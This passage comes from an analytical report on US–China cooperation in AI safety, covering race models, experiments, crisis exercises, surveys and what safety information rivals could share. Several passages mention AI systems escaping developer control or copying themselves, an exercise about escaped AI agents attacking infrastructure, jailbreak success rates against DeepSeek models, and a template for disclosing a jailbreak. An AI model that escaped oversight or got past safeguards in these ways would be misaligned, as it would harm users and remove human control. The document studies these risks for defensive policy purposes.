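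Stafford and colleagues warned in *Safety Not Guaranteed* that better safeguards could tempt a rival to use riskier systems. The pact avoids this problem because the receiver agrees to stay away from the riskiest work. That promise is also the hardest part of the pact to imagine between Washington and Beijing, because the laggard has to accept second place in the technology that matters most. Stafford and Trager note that China has declared its aim to lead the world in AI by 2030, and a country only a few months behind may be too close to the leader to agree. Chinese developers publish the weights of their best models and American developers mostly don't, so a good deal of knowledge already flows from the laggard to the leader, with no promise of restraint in return.

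### Slowing down when the rival can respond

When rivals meet just once, news about capabilities can only calm or alarm them. In a longer contest, each can also react to what the other does, and can agree to slow down if the other does too. Two American economists, Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, examined this in two 2026 papers. Both papers are about two companies, though the economists think the results might also apply to the United States and China.

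*Cooperating Against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two companies that each choose their speed of development at every moment, from 0 to a maximum of 1. Safety knowledge advances at a constant speed *g*, which is below 1 and which the companies can't influence. There is no danger as long as the more advanced company stays within what safety knowledge can handle. Once it goes further, a disaster that would end both companies' profits can strike at any time. A company's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at the lower rate β with its rival's. Pacing means that both companies advance at speed *g*.

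Whether companies race or pace depends partly on the hazard, the rate at which racing brings disaster. If the hazard is below (1 − *g*)(α − β), companies that start level at the edge of safety will not pace forever. If it is above (1 − *g*)α, pacing can sustain itself but permanent racing cannot. Between these two values, either can sustain itself.

Racing instead of pacing adds 1 − *g* to a company's speed. If both companies race, their profits grow faster by (1 − *g*)(α − β), and when the hazard is smaller than that, both would rather race. A company that speeds up while its rival's path stays the same gains more, (1 − *g*)α. When the hazard is larger than that, slowing down can be the better choice even against a rival that keeps racing. When the hazard is between these two values, each company holds back only if it expects the other to, as in the stag hunt of the previous section. With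 α at 2, β at 1 and *g* at 0.5, the two values are 0.5 and 1.

Faster progress on safety makes pacing easier. If *g* rises from 0.5 to 0.75 and the hazard is constant, both cutoffs halve, because companies give up less by staying within safe limits. This gives rivals a reason, absent from *Safety Not Guaranteed*, to share safety information. But Fudenberg and Koh show that when the hazard grows in proportion to how far capability is ahead of safety, companies can remain stuck in a race even if safety advances at almost full speed.

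In the model so far, each company sees the other's progress immediately. Real laboratories have unreleased AI models, so Fudenberg and Koh add a fixed lag between building a model and deploying it, during which the rival can't see it. Regardless of the lag, pacing fails if the danger is low and can hold if it is high enough. At moderate levels of danger, pacing holds only up to a critical lag. A company can race in secret for the whole lag and gain a lead that its rival can't close after finding out. With *g* at 0.5, six months of secret racing produces a lead worth three months of full-speed work.

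The critical lag is very sensitive to the danger. For example, with the same values and a discount rate of 3, raising a constant hazard from 0.6 to 0.9 lets pacing survive a lag about seven times as long. Only the ratio is meaningful, because the time units are arbitrary.

Fudenberg and Koh conclude that companies can gain by committing to reveal internal progress before deployment, for example by having an outside evaluator, such as the American nonprofit METR, work inside the laboratory. Between the United States and China, such evaluators would have to work on both sides, which is level 4 cooperation (verification). Fudenberg and Koh assume that an AI system poses no danger until it is deployed. This probably makes secrecy look less harmful than it is, because a system could escape its developers' control before anyone releases it.

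### How fast the news has to travel

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Racing to Ruin*, ask how quickly each company must learn that the other has stopped advancing its technology. In their model, each company advances at full speed until it stops for good. The danger comes from these advances, so it ends once both have stopped. Both companies keep earning from what they have built.

If each company sees immediately when the other stops, the race ends no later than the point where a company would stop if its rival already had. A company risks little by stopping first at that point, because it knows its rival will see this and stop too.

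With a delay, the company that stops loses ground while its rival carries on, and the danger continues. If the delay is long enough, racing forever becomes self-sustaining and disaster is certain, although other outcomes, in which both stop, may remain possible. If the delay is short enough, both companies always stop eventually, and how far they overshoot the safe point shrinks roughly in line with the delay. In one example, the longest average delay at which stopping first still pays is

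(λ − α + β) / (*r*α),

where λ is the hazard and *r* the discount rate. With λ at 1, α at 0.5, β at 0.25 and *r* at 0.1, this comes to 15 periods. Doubling the hazard raises it to 35, and doubling the discount rate cuts it to 7.5. So patient rivals who face a serious danger can manage with slow news, while a government that cares mainly about the next election needs fast news.

Faster news of whether a rival has stopped can also do harm when trust is low. Fudenberg and Koh suppose that a company's rival may be a type that never stops. Two companies might still agree to stop on the same date, or one might stop first and hope that the other follows. Fast news makes a company more willing to go first, because a willing rival will follow sooner. But it also gives each company more reason to ignore an agreed date and wait for proof that the other has stopped, since it loses little by waiting.

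In the model's example, there is only about an 8% chance that the rival is willing to stop at all. Agreeing on a date to stop can work if news takes more than about 2.3 periods to arrive, and stopping first is worthwhile if it takes less than about 0.6. With delays between those values, neither works and both companies race. If this carries over to states, a half-finished monitoring system could be worse than a slower one. The result deserves some caution because it depends on particular numbers and assumes that a company that stops can never restart. States can restart, which gives them a way to punish a rival that waits.

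### Predictions that records can test

The models predict behaviour, so they can be checked against what governments and laboratories have done. If Emery-Xu and colleagues are right, a release or test result that shows two countries are close should lead developers to hurry and cut back on safety testing, at least when a small lead seems likely to decide the race. A result that shows a wide gap should have the opposite effect. If developers hurry whatever the gap, they may be using the news mainly to justify what they already wanted to do.

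Under the pact that Stafford and Trager model, the leader should give the laggard knowledge it has already tested, in instalments, and the laggard should give up some dangerous line of work in return. The leader should make these offers once the laggard is a credible competitor but before it has nearly caught up. Stafford and Trager see this pattern in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which promised civilian nuclear help when several more states could soon have built bombs. The pact does not explain why a leader would share safety information and ask for nothing in return, but the leader might do so to avoid the other side's accidents.

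Agreements between rivals to slow AI development should become more likely after incidents that frighten both governments, and should last longer where each can quickly see what the other's laboratories have not yet released. If an agreement lasted for years without such monitoring, then either both governments thought the danger very high or Fudenberg and Koh overestimate the temptation to cheat.

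The most useful tests of the claim that competition blocks cooperation are cases where sharing would not weaken a state's position in the race. Competition gives a state little reason to withhold a safeguard that reveals none of its capabilities, does not speed up its rival and does not tempt the rival to use riskier systems. If Washington or Beijing refuses to share even a safeguard like this, the cause is more likely to be old distrust or domestic politics than the race.

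## Experiments, crisis exercises and surveys

In the race models, players calculate well and care only about their own payoffs. Real people may be more cautious or may simply copy a rival. To find out, researchers have run experiments in which people race for money, exercises in which officials respond to imagined AI crises, and surveys of what the public wants.

### A race played for money

For *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) recruited players through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. They analysed the choices of 338 people, 44% of them from South Africa. In the experiment, each player ran a company that competed with one other company for "technological supremacy".

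In each round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward one step, and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also paid more immediately. If only one player chose it, that player earned 2.4 tokens and the other earned 0.6. If both chose Unsafe, they earned 2 tokens each, and if both chose Safe, they earned 1 each. The race lasted at least five rounds, after which each round had a 20% chance of being the last. Whoever was ahead at the end won 100 tokens, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize.

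A winner who had made Unsafe moves could lose everything in a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of the player's moves that were Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the group. Players who lost the race did not face this risk. The table shows the expected earnings, in tokens, of players who never change their move, and the share of people's actual moves that were Unsafe from the second round on.

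| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Always Unsafe against always Safe | Always Safe against always Unsafe | Unsafe moves observed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 59 | 61 | 109 | 5 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27 | 49 | 5 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 7 | 12 | 5 | 56% |

When the maximum chance of losing everything is 10%, Unsafe is the better choice. At 60% and 90%, the game resembles a stag hunt: a player who makes the same move every round does best by matching the other, and two Safe players earn far more than two Unsafe ones. Even so, people chose Unsafe more than half the time. One reason may be that a single Unsafe move can be enough to win. In a nine-round race against someone who always plays Safe, it wins the whole prize and carries only a 10% chance of losing everything, even at the 90% maximum.

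Fernández Domingos and Han had registered their predictions in advance. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum of 90% than at 60%, and expected players' willingness to take risks, measured by which of six coin-toss gambles they picked, to affect their moves. Neither prediction held, but the 10% group, which the researchers added later, chose Unsafe significantly more often than the other two groups.

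The rival's last move mattered more. For a player who had just chosen Safe, the odds of switching to Unsafe were nearly twice as high if the rival had chosen Unsafe. An increase of that size would raise a 50% chance of choosing Unsafe to about 65%. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance. They had planned to use a type of model that gives each pair of players its own baseline. In a model of that type, the odds rise by only about a third, and the result narrowly misses the usual threshold for statistical significance.

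The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title suggests. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step behind was associated with 34% higher odds of choosing Unsafe. That estimate is barely significant at the 0.05 level (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out players' first-round choices (p = 0.113). After a player's own Unsafe move, the estimates are reversed, and players who were ahead were somewhat more likely to choose Unsafe again. Averaged over all situations, lagging made no clear difference. The experiment therefore only slightly supports Stafford and colleagues' prediction that a capable laggard will gamble. It gives more support to the idea that people respond to reckless behavior by acting recklessly themselves.

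To explain the results, Fernández Domingos and Han modelled a population whose members tend to copy strategies that earn more. The model has four strategies: always play Safe, always play Unsafe, open Safe and then copy the rival's last move, or open Unsafe and then copy. When earnings strongly influence which strategies members copy, always Unsafe takes over at a maximum risk of 10%, opening Unsafe and then copying takes over at 60%, and opening Safe and then copying takes over at 90%. The model gets the order of the groups roughly right, but it fits the data best when a good deal of behaviour is random, and the researchers chose its strategies after seeing what people did. The hopeful result at 90% also relies on an odd feature of the game, in which a player who opens Safe and then copies an Unsafe rival stays half a step behind, loses the race and so escapes the setback.

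In this game, reckless players endangered only themselves, whereas a shared risk threatens everyone, including those who lose the race. Players therefore never had to weigh a rival's victory against a common disaster, which is the central choice in Armstrong's model. Every player also had a rival, and without a comparison group that worked alone or with a partner, the results can't show how much of the Unsafe play came from competition. The players were anonymous adults who could earn at most £5 in bonuses and saw every move the other made, whereas governments have advisers and voters and usually learn what a rival's laboratories are doing late or not at all.

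### Officials in imagined crises

Crisis exercises use participants who more closely resemble the people who would make the decisions. Officials or experts act as a government for a few hours, receive alarming news and argue about what to do.

An early example is Intelligence Rising, a game in which teams play AI companies and governments such as the United States and China. According to Axios' *Seeing the future of AI — through a board game* (2025), the game's developers found that the companies generally ended up racing and stressed safety to governments while often neglecting it internally. Governments that thought they were losing sometimes used military force to stop the leader from deploying its AI, an option that Armstrong's and Stafford's models leave out. But the game casts every player as a competitor in an AI race, and its designers also wanted to teach people about catastrophic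 risks, so races and catastrophes were likely to feature in the results.

RAND, an American research institute, has since run two-hour exercises on a larger scale. By October 2025 it had completed 52 runs of nine scenarios, according to Girven, a member of the team. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes the scenario that bears most directly on rivalry. In six runs, players acted as senior American officials advising the president. They first learned from US intelligence that the Chinese Communist Party had decided to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company announced that it had crossed a threshold it regarded as AGI, and asked for government support.

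Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to hold back China's progress or speed up America's. Those who put safety first were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with China. Players who thought the first country to reach AGI would gain an advantage over the others wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. Their belief corresponds to high decisiveness in the race models.

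Participants in the exercise received the same news about the same rival and reached opposite conclusions. This is some of the better evidence that competition alone does not determine whether countries cooperate, and it suggests that much depends on who makes the decisions. Six runs can't show how common each view is among real officials, though. Nobody played the Chinese government either, so the players who wanted an understanding with it never found out whether they could get one.

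In the scenario, RAND also told every group that China was racing to AGI, a claim that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum doubted in the same year. RAND could have tested how much this mattered by giving some groups the news from the American company without the report about China. Because it didn't, the exercise can't show what participants would have recommended if they had not believed they were in a race.

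In *Red Kraken*, an exercise run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a bipartisan group from two House committees played Washington and an AI agent played Beijing. The agent was trained on Chinese doctrine and more than 150 documented Chinese cyber operations. Because an opponent modeled on past attacks will probably attack, the exercise can help Congress prepare for a hostile China, but it provides little evidence of how Beijing would respond to an offer to share safety information.

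Other exercises begin with a danger that no rival state intended. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes a worldwide cyberattack by AI agents that have escaped human control. Players prioritized faster analysis of AI and cyber incidents, sturdier critical infrastructure and a response plan written before the crisis, all of which the US government could arrange domestically. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten exercises, with 119 participants, about a virus made with AI. The resulting proposals include early warning of outbreaks and more intelligence and counterintelligence work. Early warning would work better with data from abroad, including from China, but more spying is unlikely to encourage other countries to share it.

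Governments can fail to share information even when they are not rivals. *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* (Shamir, van Soest and colleagues, 2026) describes sessions for senior officials in Germany, the Netherlands and France, with 15 to 20 in each. The officials played cabinet members responding to criminals who used a fictional government-backed model, FlowGPT, for large-scale cyberattacks. International talks moved too slowly to help during the crisis, and the governments had to rely on whatever the developer chose to tell them. If friendly governments have this problem, the United States and China would too, even on good terms, unless they had agreed beforehand on whom to call and what to say.

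### What Americans and Chinese want

YouGov's *U.S.-China Relations* (2026) found that most Americans oppose sharing AI research with Chinese companies. Of the 1,068 adult citizens surveyed in May, 53% said US companies should not share it, 10% said they should, and 36% were not sure. Support was higher for sharing medical research, at 39%. But more respondents wanted a closer relationship with China (35%) than a more distant one (15%).

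Long-standing distrust alone does not easily explain the gap between AI and medicine, because it should affect both. Americans seem to see AI as something a rival could use against them, or at least profit from. But "artificial intelligence research" covers far more than safety information, so it is unclear from the answers how people would feel about sharing a safeguard that gave China no advantage. On cooperation in general, Third Way's *Americans Want to Outperform China, Not Fight It* (2026) found that 69% wanted the US government to work with China where the two countries' interests align. Third Way is an advocacy group, and the question did not mention AI.

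Most Americans also want their country to lead in AI. In Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a June survey of 3,488 adults, 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to be the world leader in developing AI, and another 34% said it was somewhat important. Yet 36% thought China was more advanced and only 12% thought the United States was, although the United States is ahead by nearly every measurement. If officials share this mistake, or feel they must respond to it, the United States could act as if it were behind.

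RAND's *Majority of Americans See U.S. Leadership in AI as Crucial, Survey Finds* (2025) attributes worry about Chinese leadership in AI to broader views of China rather than to fears about AI. In a survey of 2,000 Americans that spring, people who knew more about AI cared more about American leadership but were no more worried about Chinese leadership. RAND's inference is reasonable but indirect. YouGov's comparison of AI with medicine addresses sharing more directly, and it suggests that AI also raises concerns of its own.

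Chinese respondents worry more about rivalry with the United States than about uncontrolled AI. *Chinese Outlook on International Security* (2025), from Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, reports an online survey conducted in July and September 2025, in which 2,000 adults rated 17 threats to China from 1 to 5. US-China strategic competition ranked first, at 3.60, and "uncontrolled" general and super AI ranked thirteenth, at 2.86. About 79% thought that the United States was trying to contain China's rise.

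Surveys suggest that the Chinese public sees the United States as a threat but is open to some cooperation with it. China Focus' *Threat and Opportunity* (2026) reports that 73% of Chinese respondents saw the United States as a threat, but that the public also counted technological innovation among the areas of greatest mutual interest. Kafura, Smeltz and colleagues (2025), in *Chinese Public Wants a Balanced Approach to the United States*, found that a majority favored a mix of cooperation and containment. Neither result is about AI safety. The closest Chinese evidence is *How Do Elite Chinese Students Feel About the Risks of AI*, an April 2024 survey of 510 students at Tsinghua and 518 at Peking University. Only about 26% believed that AI would develop safely regardless of the level of cooperation between China and the United States, according to the Jamestown Foundation. Some of these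 students may later hold senior posts, but they are not typical of the public, and AI has changed a lot since they answered.

One study gave people in both countries the same choices. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026), in *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, showed 14,239 people in seven countries pairs of imaginary AI rules and asked which they preferred. The rules varied at random in whether they put safety or innovation first, whether governments or companies were in charge, and whether they were national or international, so the researchers could measure how much each feature changed people's choices.

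Across all seven countries, respondents were 12 percentage points more likely to choose a proposal that put safety first than one that put innovation first. The preference for international over national rules was about a quarter as strong. People in Brazil, Germany, India, South Africa and Britain preferred international rules, but in the two leading AI powers, Chinese respondents preferred national rules and Americans had no clear preference. Lundgren and Tallberg see a parallel with trade and environmental politics, where opinion follows a country's competitive position. This fits the claim that competition discourages cooperation, but the evidence comes from only two countries, and large powers may dislike international rules whether or not they are competing. The question also did not name a partner, so Americans who favour international rules may be thinking of cooperation with Britain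 rather than China.

This study did not include Russians. Neither did *Beyond Killer Robots* (2026), which surveyed 1,000 people on military AI in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Taiwan. The two studies therefore can't show whether Russians want cooperation on AI risks. The surveys in this section also don't report the views of AI experts as a group.

### Whether talk of a race changes the answer

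Support for AI safety rules in the United States is high when poll questions don't mention China. In 2025, Gallup found that 80% of American adults wanted to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if development slowed, while 9% wanted the fastest possible development even with fewer rules. *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* (Swartz, 2026) reports an April survey of 2,702 registered voters that did mention China. A majority still preferred stricter rules even if China might take the lead. The published summary gives no percentages, so it is impossible to tell how much mentioning China reduced support. America's New Majority Project, a political polling group, concluded from an older poll that the threat of China taking the lead can weaken support for restrictions, although rapid development was still a minority position.

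These polls suggest that talk of a race shrinks the majority in favor of safety rules but doesn't eliminate it. However, the polls differed in their respondents, questions and dates, and none of them tested the effect properly by describing AI as a race to a random half of respondents and as a shared danger to the rest. The polls also covered domestic rules, and a voter can want strict rules for American companies and still want to hold China back. Swartz found majorities for both in an earlier survey, from March 2025.

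The closest thing to such a test is the Tsinghua survey. The Center for International Security and Strategy gave some groups news reports about US-China trade, then asked everyone to rate the United States out of 100. The average rating was 35 among people who read negative reports, 41 among those who read none, and 48 among those who read positive ones. News about an AI race might have a similar effect, but people may forget such reports within days, and those who think better of a country may still not support sharing information with it.

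Even firm public support may not change policy. Lundgren and Tallberg judge that the American approach, which emphasises innovation and leaves much to companies, is the furthest from what people want, including Americans. More than a third of YouGov's respondents had no opinion on sharing AI research with China, so the president and Congress have even more room to make their own choices on that issue.

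## Which safety information experts think rivals can share

In most race models, a safeguard is a single thing that one state can give to another. Real safety information takes many forms, and some are much riskier to share than others. Several groups of researchers have tried to work out which forms rivals could share. Their conclusions are informed judgements based on how the technology works and what governments have written, not on observations of rivals sharing information.

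### Sorting research by what it could give away

In *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) examined the risks of cooperation in four areas of research where it had begun or had prominent supporters. Joint work might advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, or help one rival more than the other. It might expose secrets, including some that are not about AI. For example, researchers estimating how much damage AI could do to a country's networks need to know where those networks are weak. Joint work might also give a hostile partner the access to plant a hidden flaw.

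Bucknall and colleagues judged that rivals could cooperate more easily on verification research and shared protocols than on infrastructure and evaluations. Verification research is the search for technical ways to check claims about an AI system or the computers behind it, such as how much computing power a training run used. Checking a claim doesn't usually make a model more capable, and both sides can agree in advance on what an inspector may see. For example, the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries let each other fly unarmed surveillance aircraft over their territory, fixed the resolution of the sensors. But an inspector who visits a data centre to count chips also sees how the building is protected, and a rival who helps design a checking device could build in a way to cheat it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools in public and paying people to find flaws. Joint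 development also helps because each government is more likely to trust a device it helped design.

Two governments can do this research without promising each other anything, so it is level 3 cooperation, one step below verifying commitments. The tools were still immature in 2025. For example, methods for proving mathematically that software meets its specification did not yet work on language models.

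Shared protocols are written procedures and standards, which might cover what a company's safety plan should contain, what counts as an AI incident, or how to protect a model's weights from theft. They carry little risk because they mostly record what both sides already know and don't require access to anyone else's systems. The main danger is political, since states and companies push for standards that favour their own products. Bucknall and colleagues regard such misuse as the exception, but give the example of Chinese firms that got standards adopted by the International Telecommunication Union, a UN agency, and could then use that adoption to justify imposing them on foreign companies in China.

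Infrastructure, meaning the computers and software on which researchers run safety experiments, is harder to share because it has so many uses. A computing cluster large enough for serious safety research can also train a dangerous model, and a partner could tamper with the cluster. But a rival would find it harder to hide its progress on a shared cluster. Britain's Inspect and Singapore's Moonshot, two software packages for testing models, are much less sensitive because they reveal little about anyone's national systems.

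Evaluations are tests of what a model can do and how safely it behaves. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need techniques that bring out its best performance, and a rival can use the same techniques to improve its products. For example, telling a model to "think step by step" raised scores on many tasks, and some developers then built the instruction into their models. A good test of a dangerous ability also gives anyone who wants that ability a score to aim for. Tests for false or biased answers avoid most of these problems, as does research on whether test questions have leaked into a model's training data.

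The risk therefore varies a good deal within each area, so a government would learn more by judging the particular test or tool than its category. Bucknall and colleagues also left the benefits of cooperation for later work, so the safest topics, such as agreeing on a definition of an AI incident, are not necessarily the most useful.

That paper's 22 authors all worked at Western institutions. Chinese scientists have since put their names to a similar view in *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which had more than 100 contributors, including employees of Alibaba, Huawei, OpenAI and Anthropic. It calls research on managing AI's risks "often an area of mutual interest", at least outside sensitive intellectual property. But it cites Bucknall and colleagues for this, and two of them, Yoshua Bengio and Sören Mindermann, helped lead the Consensus, so the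 agreement among experts is less independent than the number of contributors suggests.

### What American and Chinese documents have in common

Rivals will have little to exchange if they worry about different things. *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance* (Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) compares 44 government and company documents, 30 Chinese and 14 American, collected in April 2024. It leaves out international declarations to focus on what each side told its own people. Researchers fluent in Chinese and English picked out 430 passages about AI risks or ways of governing AI, then judged how closely the two countries' understanding matched.

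| Overlap | Risks | Ways of governing AI |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Poor reliability; too little information for users | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and others |
| Moderate | Failure in unusual conditions; bias; systems that nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | Outside audits; licensing or registration; watermarking; evaluations; adversarial testing |
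| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure of information; limits on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agreed more about the risks than about how to address them. But Daniel Castro of ITIF, a Washington technology think tank, argues that they can still report incidents and test models together without similar laws.

The American and Chinese documents agreed most about ordinary product quality. They overlapped only partly on dangerous capabilities, the category that includes most of the risks that cross borders. Both sides mentioned chemical and biological weapons, for example, but framed the danger differently. American documents focused on how much a model would add to what an attacker could already find on the internet. A state-linked Chinese institute tested whether models would produce forbidden content, and listed hazardous chemicals alongside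 gambling and pornography. One draft of a Chinese safety standard mentioned the use of AI to make chemical or biological weapons, but a later draft did not. American documents also had much more about AI escaping human control. Both sides were concerned about the theft of model weights.

Because of these differences, tests that both countries call safety evaluations may measure different things. If the countries exchanged results, each might learn little about the danger it cares about most.

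The Chinese side has since moved closer to the American one. *America and China Can Make AI Safer* (Knight and Singer, 2026) describes an official Chinese framework from September 2025 that warns about AI-assisted weapons and about AI copying itself beyond human control. Two months earlier, the state-backed Shanghai AI Lab had tested 18 models for seven kinds of extreme risk.

The American half of the comparison is out of date. Of the 189 American passages, 161 came from executive branch documents, and Siddiqui and colleagues relied heavily on President Biden's executive order on AI, which the Trump administration has revoked. They also didn't calculate how consistently readers classified the passages, which is a standard check in this kind of research. However, two authors did rate each overlap separately and then settle their disagreements.

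Siddiqui and colleagues recommend that the two governments discuss tests for capabilities that affect national security, and ways to keep powerful models away from terrorists and criminals. This seems to conflict with the judgement that evaluations are a difficult area, although Saad Siddiqui is a lead author of both papers. The two positions are compatible if officials agree on which dangers to test for and what result would be unacceptable, without showing each other the most sensitive parts of the tests.

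### Better brakes and faster driving

Sharing safety methods could also make a rival stronger. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) warns that many methods for making AI safer can also make it more capable or serve purposes that Americans oppose. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to give answers that people rate highly, can teach a model to respect freedom or to follow Communist Party ideology. A developer can use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack. Research into how models work internally has occasionally inspired more efficient designs, which are especially useful to developers who are short of chips.

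RAND also worries that sharing a safety method could increase risk even if the method added nothing to a model's abilities. Drivers with better seatbelts and brakes may go faster and take more risks. Similarly, if China could control its AI better, it might use AI in more places, including weapons. A system that was somewhat safer but still unreliable could then start a military crisis. Stafford and colleagues identified the same danger with their model.

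One objection to secrecy is that it only delays China's researchers, who will discover most of the same methods anyway. RAND accepts that this is partly true but argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, instead compares how much a technique improves safety with how much it improves capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Sheehan argues, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. This is a good answer to the worry that sharing safety techniques would make rivals more capable, but the percentages are only illustrative, and officials would have to estimate the real ones before they knew how a rival would use the technique. A rival could also respond to a 25% improvement in safety by taking more risks.

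The behaviour of Chinese developers suggests that this problem is smaller for commercial AI than for weapons. Knight and Singer cite US government research in which standard jailbreaks (ways of getting past a model's safeguards) drew harmful responses from DeepSeek's models 94% of the time, compared with 8% for similar American models. DeepSeek released its models anyway. If weak safeguards don't stop a company from releasing a model, better ones will probably reduce harm more than they speed up releases. RAND's worry is more convincing for weapons, because military commanders may be more reluctant to use a system they can't control.

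RAND suggests that officials concentrate on non-technical topics, such as how companies should manage risk, how to run a government safety institute, and which thresholds should cause alarm. A threshold might be a commitment that if a model can help a novice make a biological weapon, its developer must have certain protections in place before releasing it. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning Washington think tank, proposed in September 2026 that the two governments define what would count as a "genuine security threat" and justify slowing down frontier AI. RAND acknowledges that such conversations could still help China deploy AI faster, but they would give away fewer technical secrets.

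The United States could also learn from China. When RAND wrote, all three of China's regulations on AI systems already required some form of incident reporting, which American officials were still discussing. Sheehan adds that China has years of experience registering and testing models, and thinks Americans could learn from this without copying China's controls on speech.

A government can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold without testing it, so Sheehan puts more weight on technical exchange than RAND does, and considers shared approaches to testing for dangerous abilities among the most valuable things talks could produce. If that proved too risky, the two sides could move to broader topics. *The Closing Window* (2026) goes further and proposes that rivals tell each other where their main AI data centres are and what their unreleased models can do. This is mostly capability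 information, which can calm or alarm a rival.

### Doubts in Washington and conditions in China

Some American sceptics object mainly to working with China, whatever the topic. In Force Distance Times' *Cooperate or Compete?* (2024), Emily de la Bruyère and Nathan Picarsic of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish Washington think tank, predict that Beijing would offer to cooperate on AI safety in return for access to American technology, then break its promises. They recall that after Westinghouse agreed to help build Chinese nuclear reactors, entities tied to the Chinese government stole its designs. They also accuse Beijing of withholding information early in the COVID-19 pandemic.

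These cases are not about AI, which supports the view that the distrust is older than the AI race. But de la Bruyère and Picarsic argue that the Communist Party treats AI as a zero-sum contest, so in their view the race adds to the distrust. Senator Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, told Semafor after the May 2026 summit in Beijing that talks would probably involve theft of intellectual property.

R Street Institute's *AI Dialogue with China* supports talks and crisis channels but advises the United States not to sign any agreement, because the institute, which favours free markets, sees no way to tell whether an AI programme is complying or cheating. This is a serious objection to agreements on restraint, but it matters much less for sharing warnings or advice on testing, which requires no promise about future behaviour. It also strengthens the case for research on verification.

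Supporters of talks share some of these concerns. *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (MacCarthy and Schonander, 2026) proposes a modest exchange of technical best practices that leaves out export controls, open-source policy and Chinese access to American models. Sheehan would leave the talks if Chinese officials were interested only in trading safety work for chips. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that some former US officials think talks would help the United States compete, because Washington would learn about China's advances and vulnerabilities. That argument may persuade Americans, but it also gives Beijing a reason to share less information.

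*China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, a newsletter from around the time of the May summit, summarises several proposals by Chinese scholars. Cai Cuihong of Fudan University proposed exchanging incident reports, methods for evaluating models and experience with red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses, on the condition that the exchange goes both ways. Cai said that China would not accept being "folded passively" into frameworks that the United States had defined alone, and warned against using AI security as an excuse to restrict open-source models and scientific exchange.

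Xiao (2026), in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, lists similar topics and thinks the main obstacles are political. Xiao argues that progress would be easier if governments avoided new sanctions just before a meeting, and if researchers didn't fear that attending one would make later travel harder. The suggestion about sanctions conflicts with the American wish to keep export controls out of the talks. Xiao's earlier essay, *Beyond the AI Race*, argues that talk of a race makes sharing information politically sensitive. If so, competition can block an exchange even when the information would give the rival no advantage.

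### A warning about a broken safeguard

In their 2023 commitments to the White House, quoted in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025), American companies promised to work towards telling each other and governments about "attempts to circumvent safeguards", such as jailbreaks. Telling a Chinese developer about a new jailbreak is more delicate, even if it works on Chinese models as well as American ones.

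Knight and Singer propose sharing how to look for a risk but not the details of what the search finds. They think the two countries can discuss protections outside the model, such as content filters and limits on use, and how to organise red teams. They would leave out specific attack tactics and anything that requires access to a model's inner workings. A warning about the imagined jailbreak that follows this rule might look like this:

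| Subject | What the warning could contain | What it should leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Weakness | The general type of attack and the kinds of model affected | The exact prompts, or software that generates them |
| Harm | The kind of dangerous task it unlocked, and how serious this was | The harmful answers |
| Testing | How to set up a safe check for the weakness | Techniques that bring out a model's best performance |
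| Protection | Which filters or limits on use helped | Training methods and details of the model's design |
| Urgency | Whether attackers are already using it, and whom to contact | How the company detected them |

The description of the weakness is the hardest part of the warning to write. It must be precise enough for the Chinese developer to find the problem, but too much detail may let anyone who sees the warning attack American models. The American company could repair its own model first, although the Chinese model's users would remain exposed in the meantime.

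The Chinese developer gets a chance to protect its users, many of whom are outside China. The United States benefits because criminals could otherwise use the Chinese model against American targets. These benefits are smaller for open-weight models because the developer can't fix copies that people have already downloaded.

Such a warning would reveal little about how to build a better model and would contain no code or designs to steal. It is also simple, which makes it easier to share. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) recounts political scientist Jeffrey Ding's finding that more complex nuclear safety technologies required more trust and closer technical cooperation. Competition to build more capable models therefore gives the American company only a weak reason to withhold the warning.

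Commercial embarrassment may be a stronger reason, because a warning can sound like an accusation. Xiao describes how China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, after which Alibaba banned internal use of Claude. A developer is more likely to welcome a private warning before any public notice. Xiao suggests that the two governments begin by naming emergency contacts in the relevant agencies.

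## Safety cooperation between rivals during and after the Cold War

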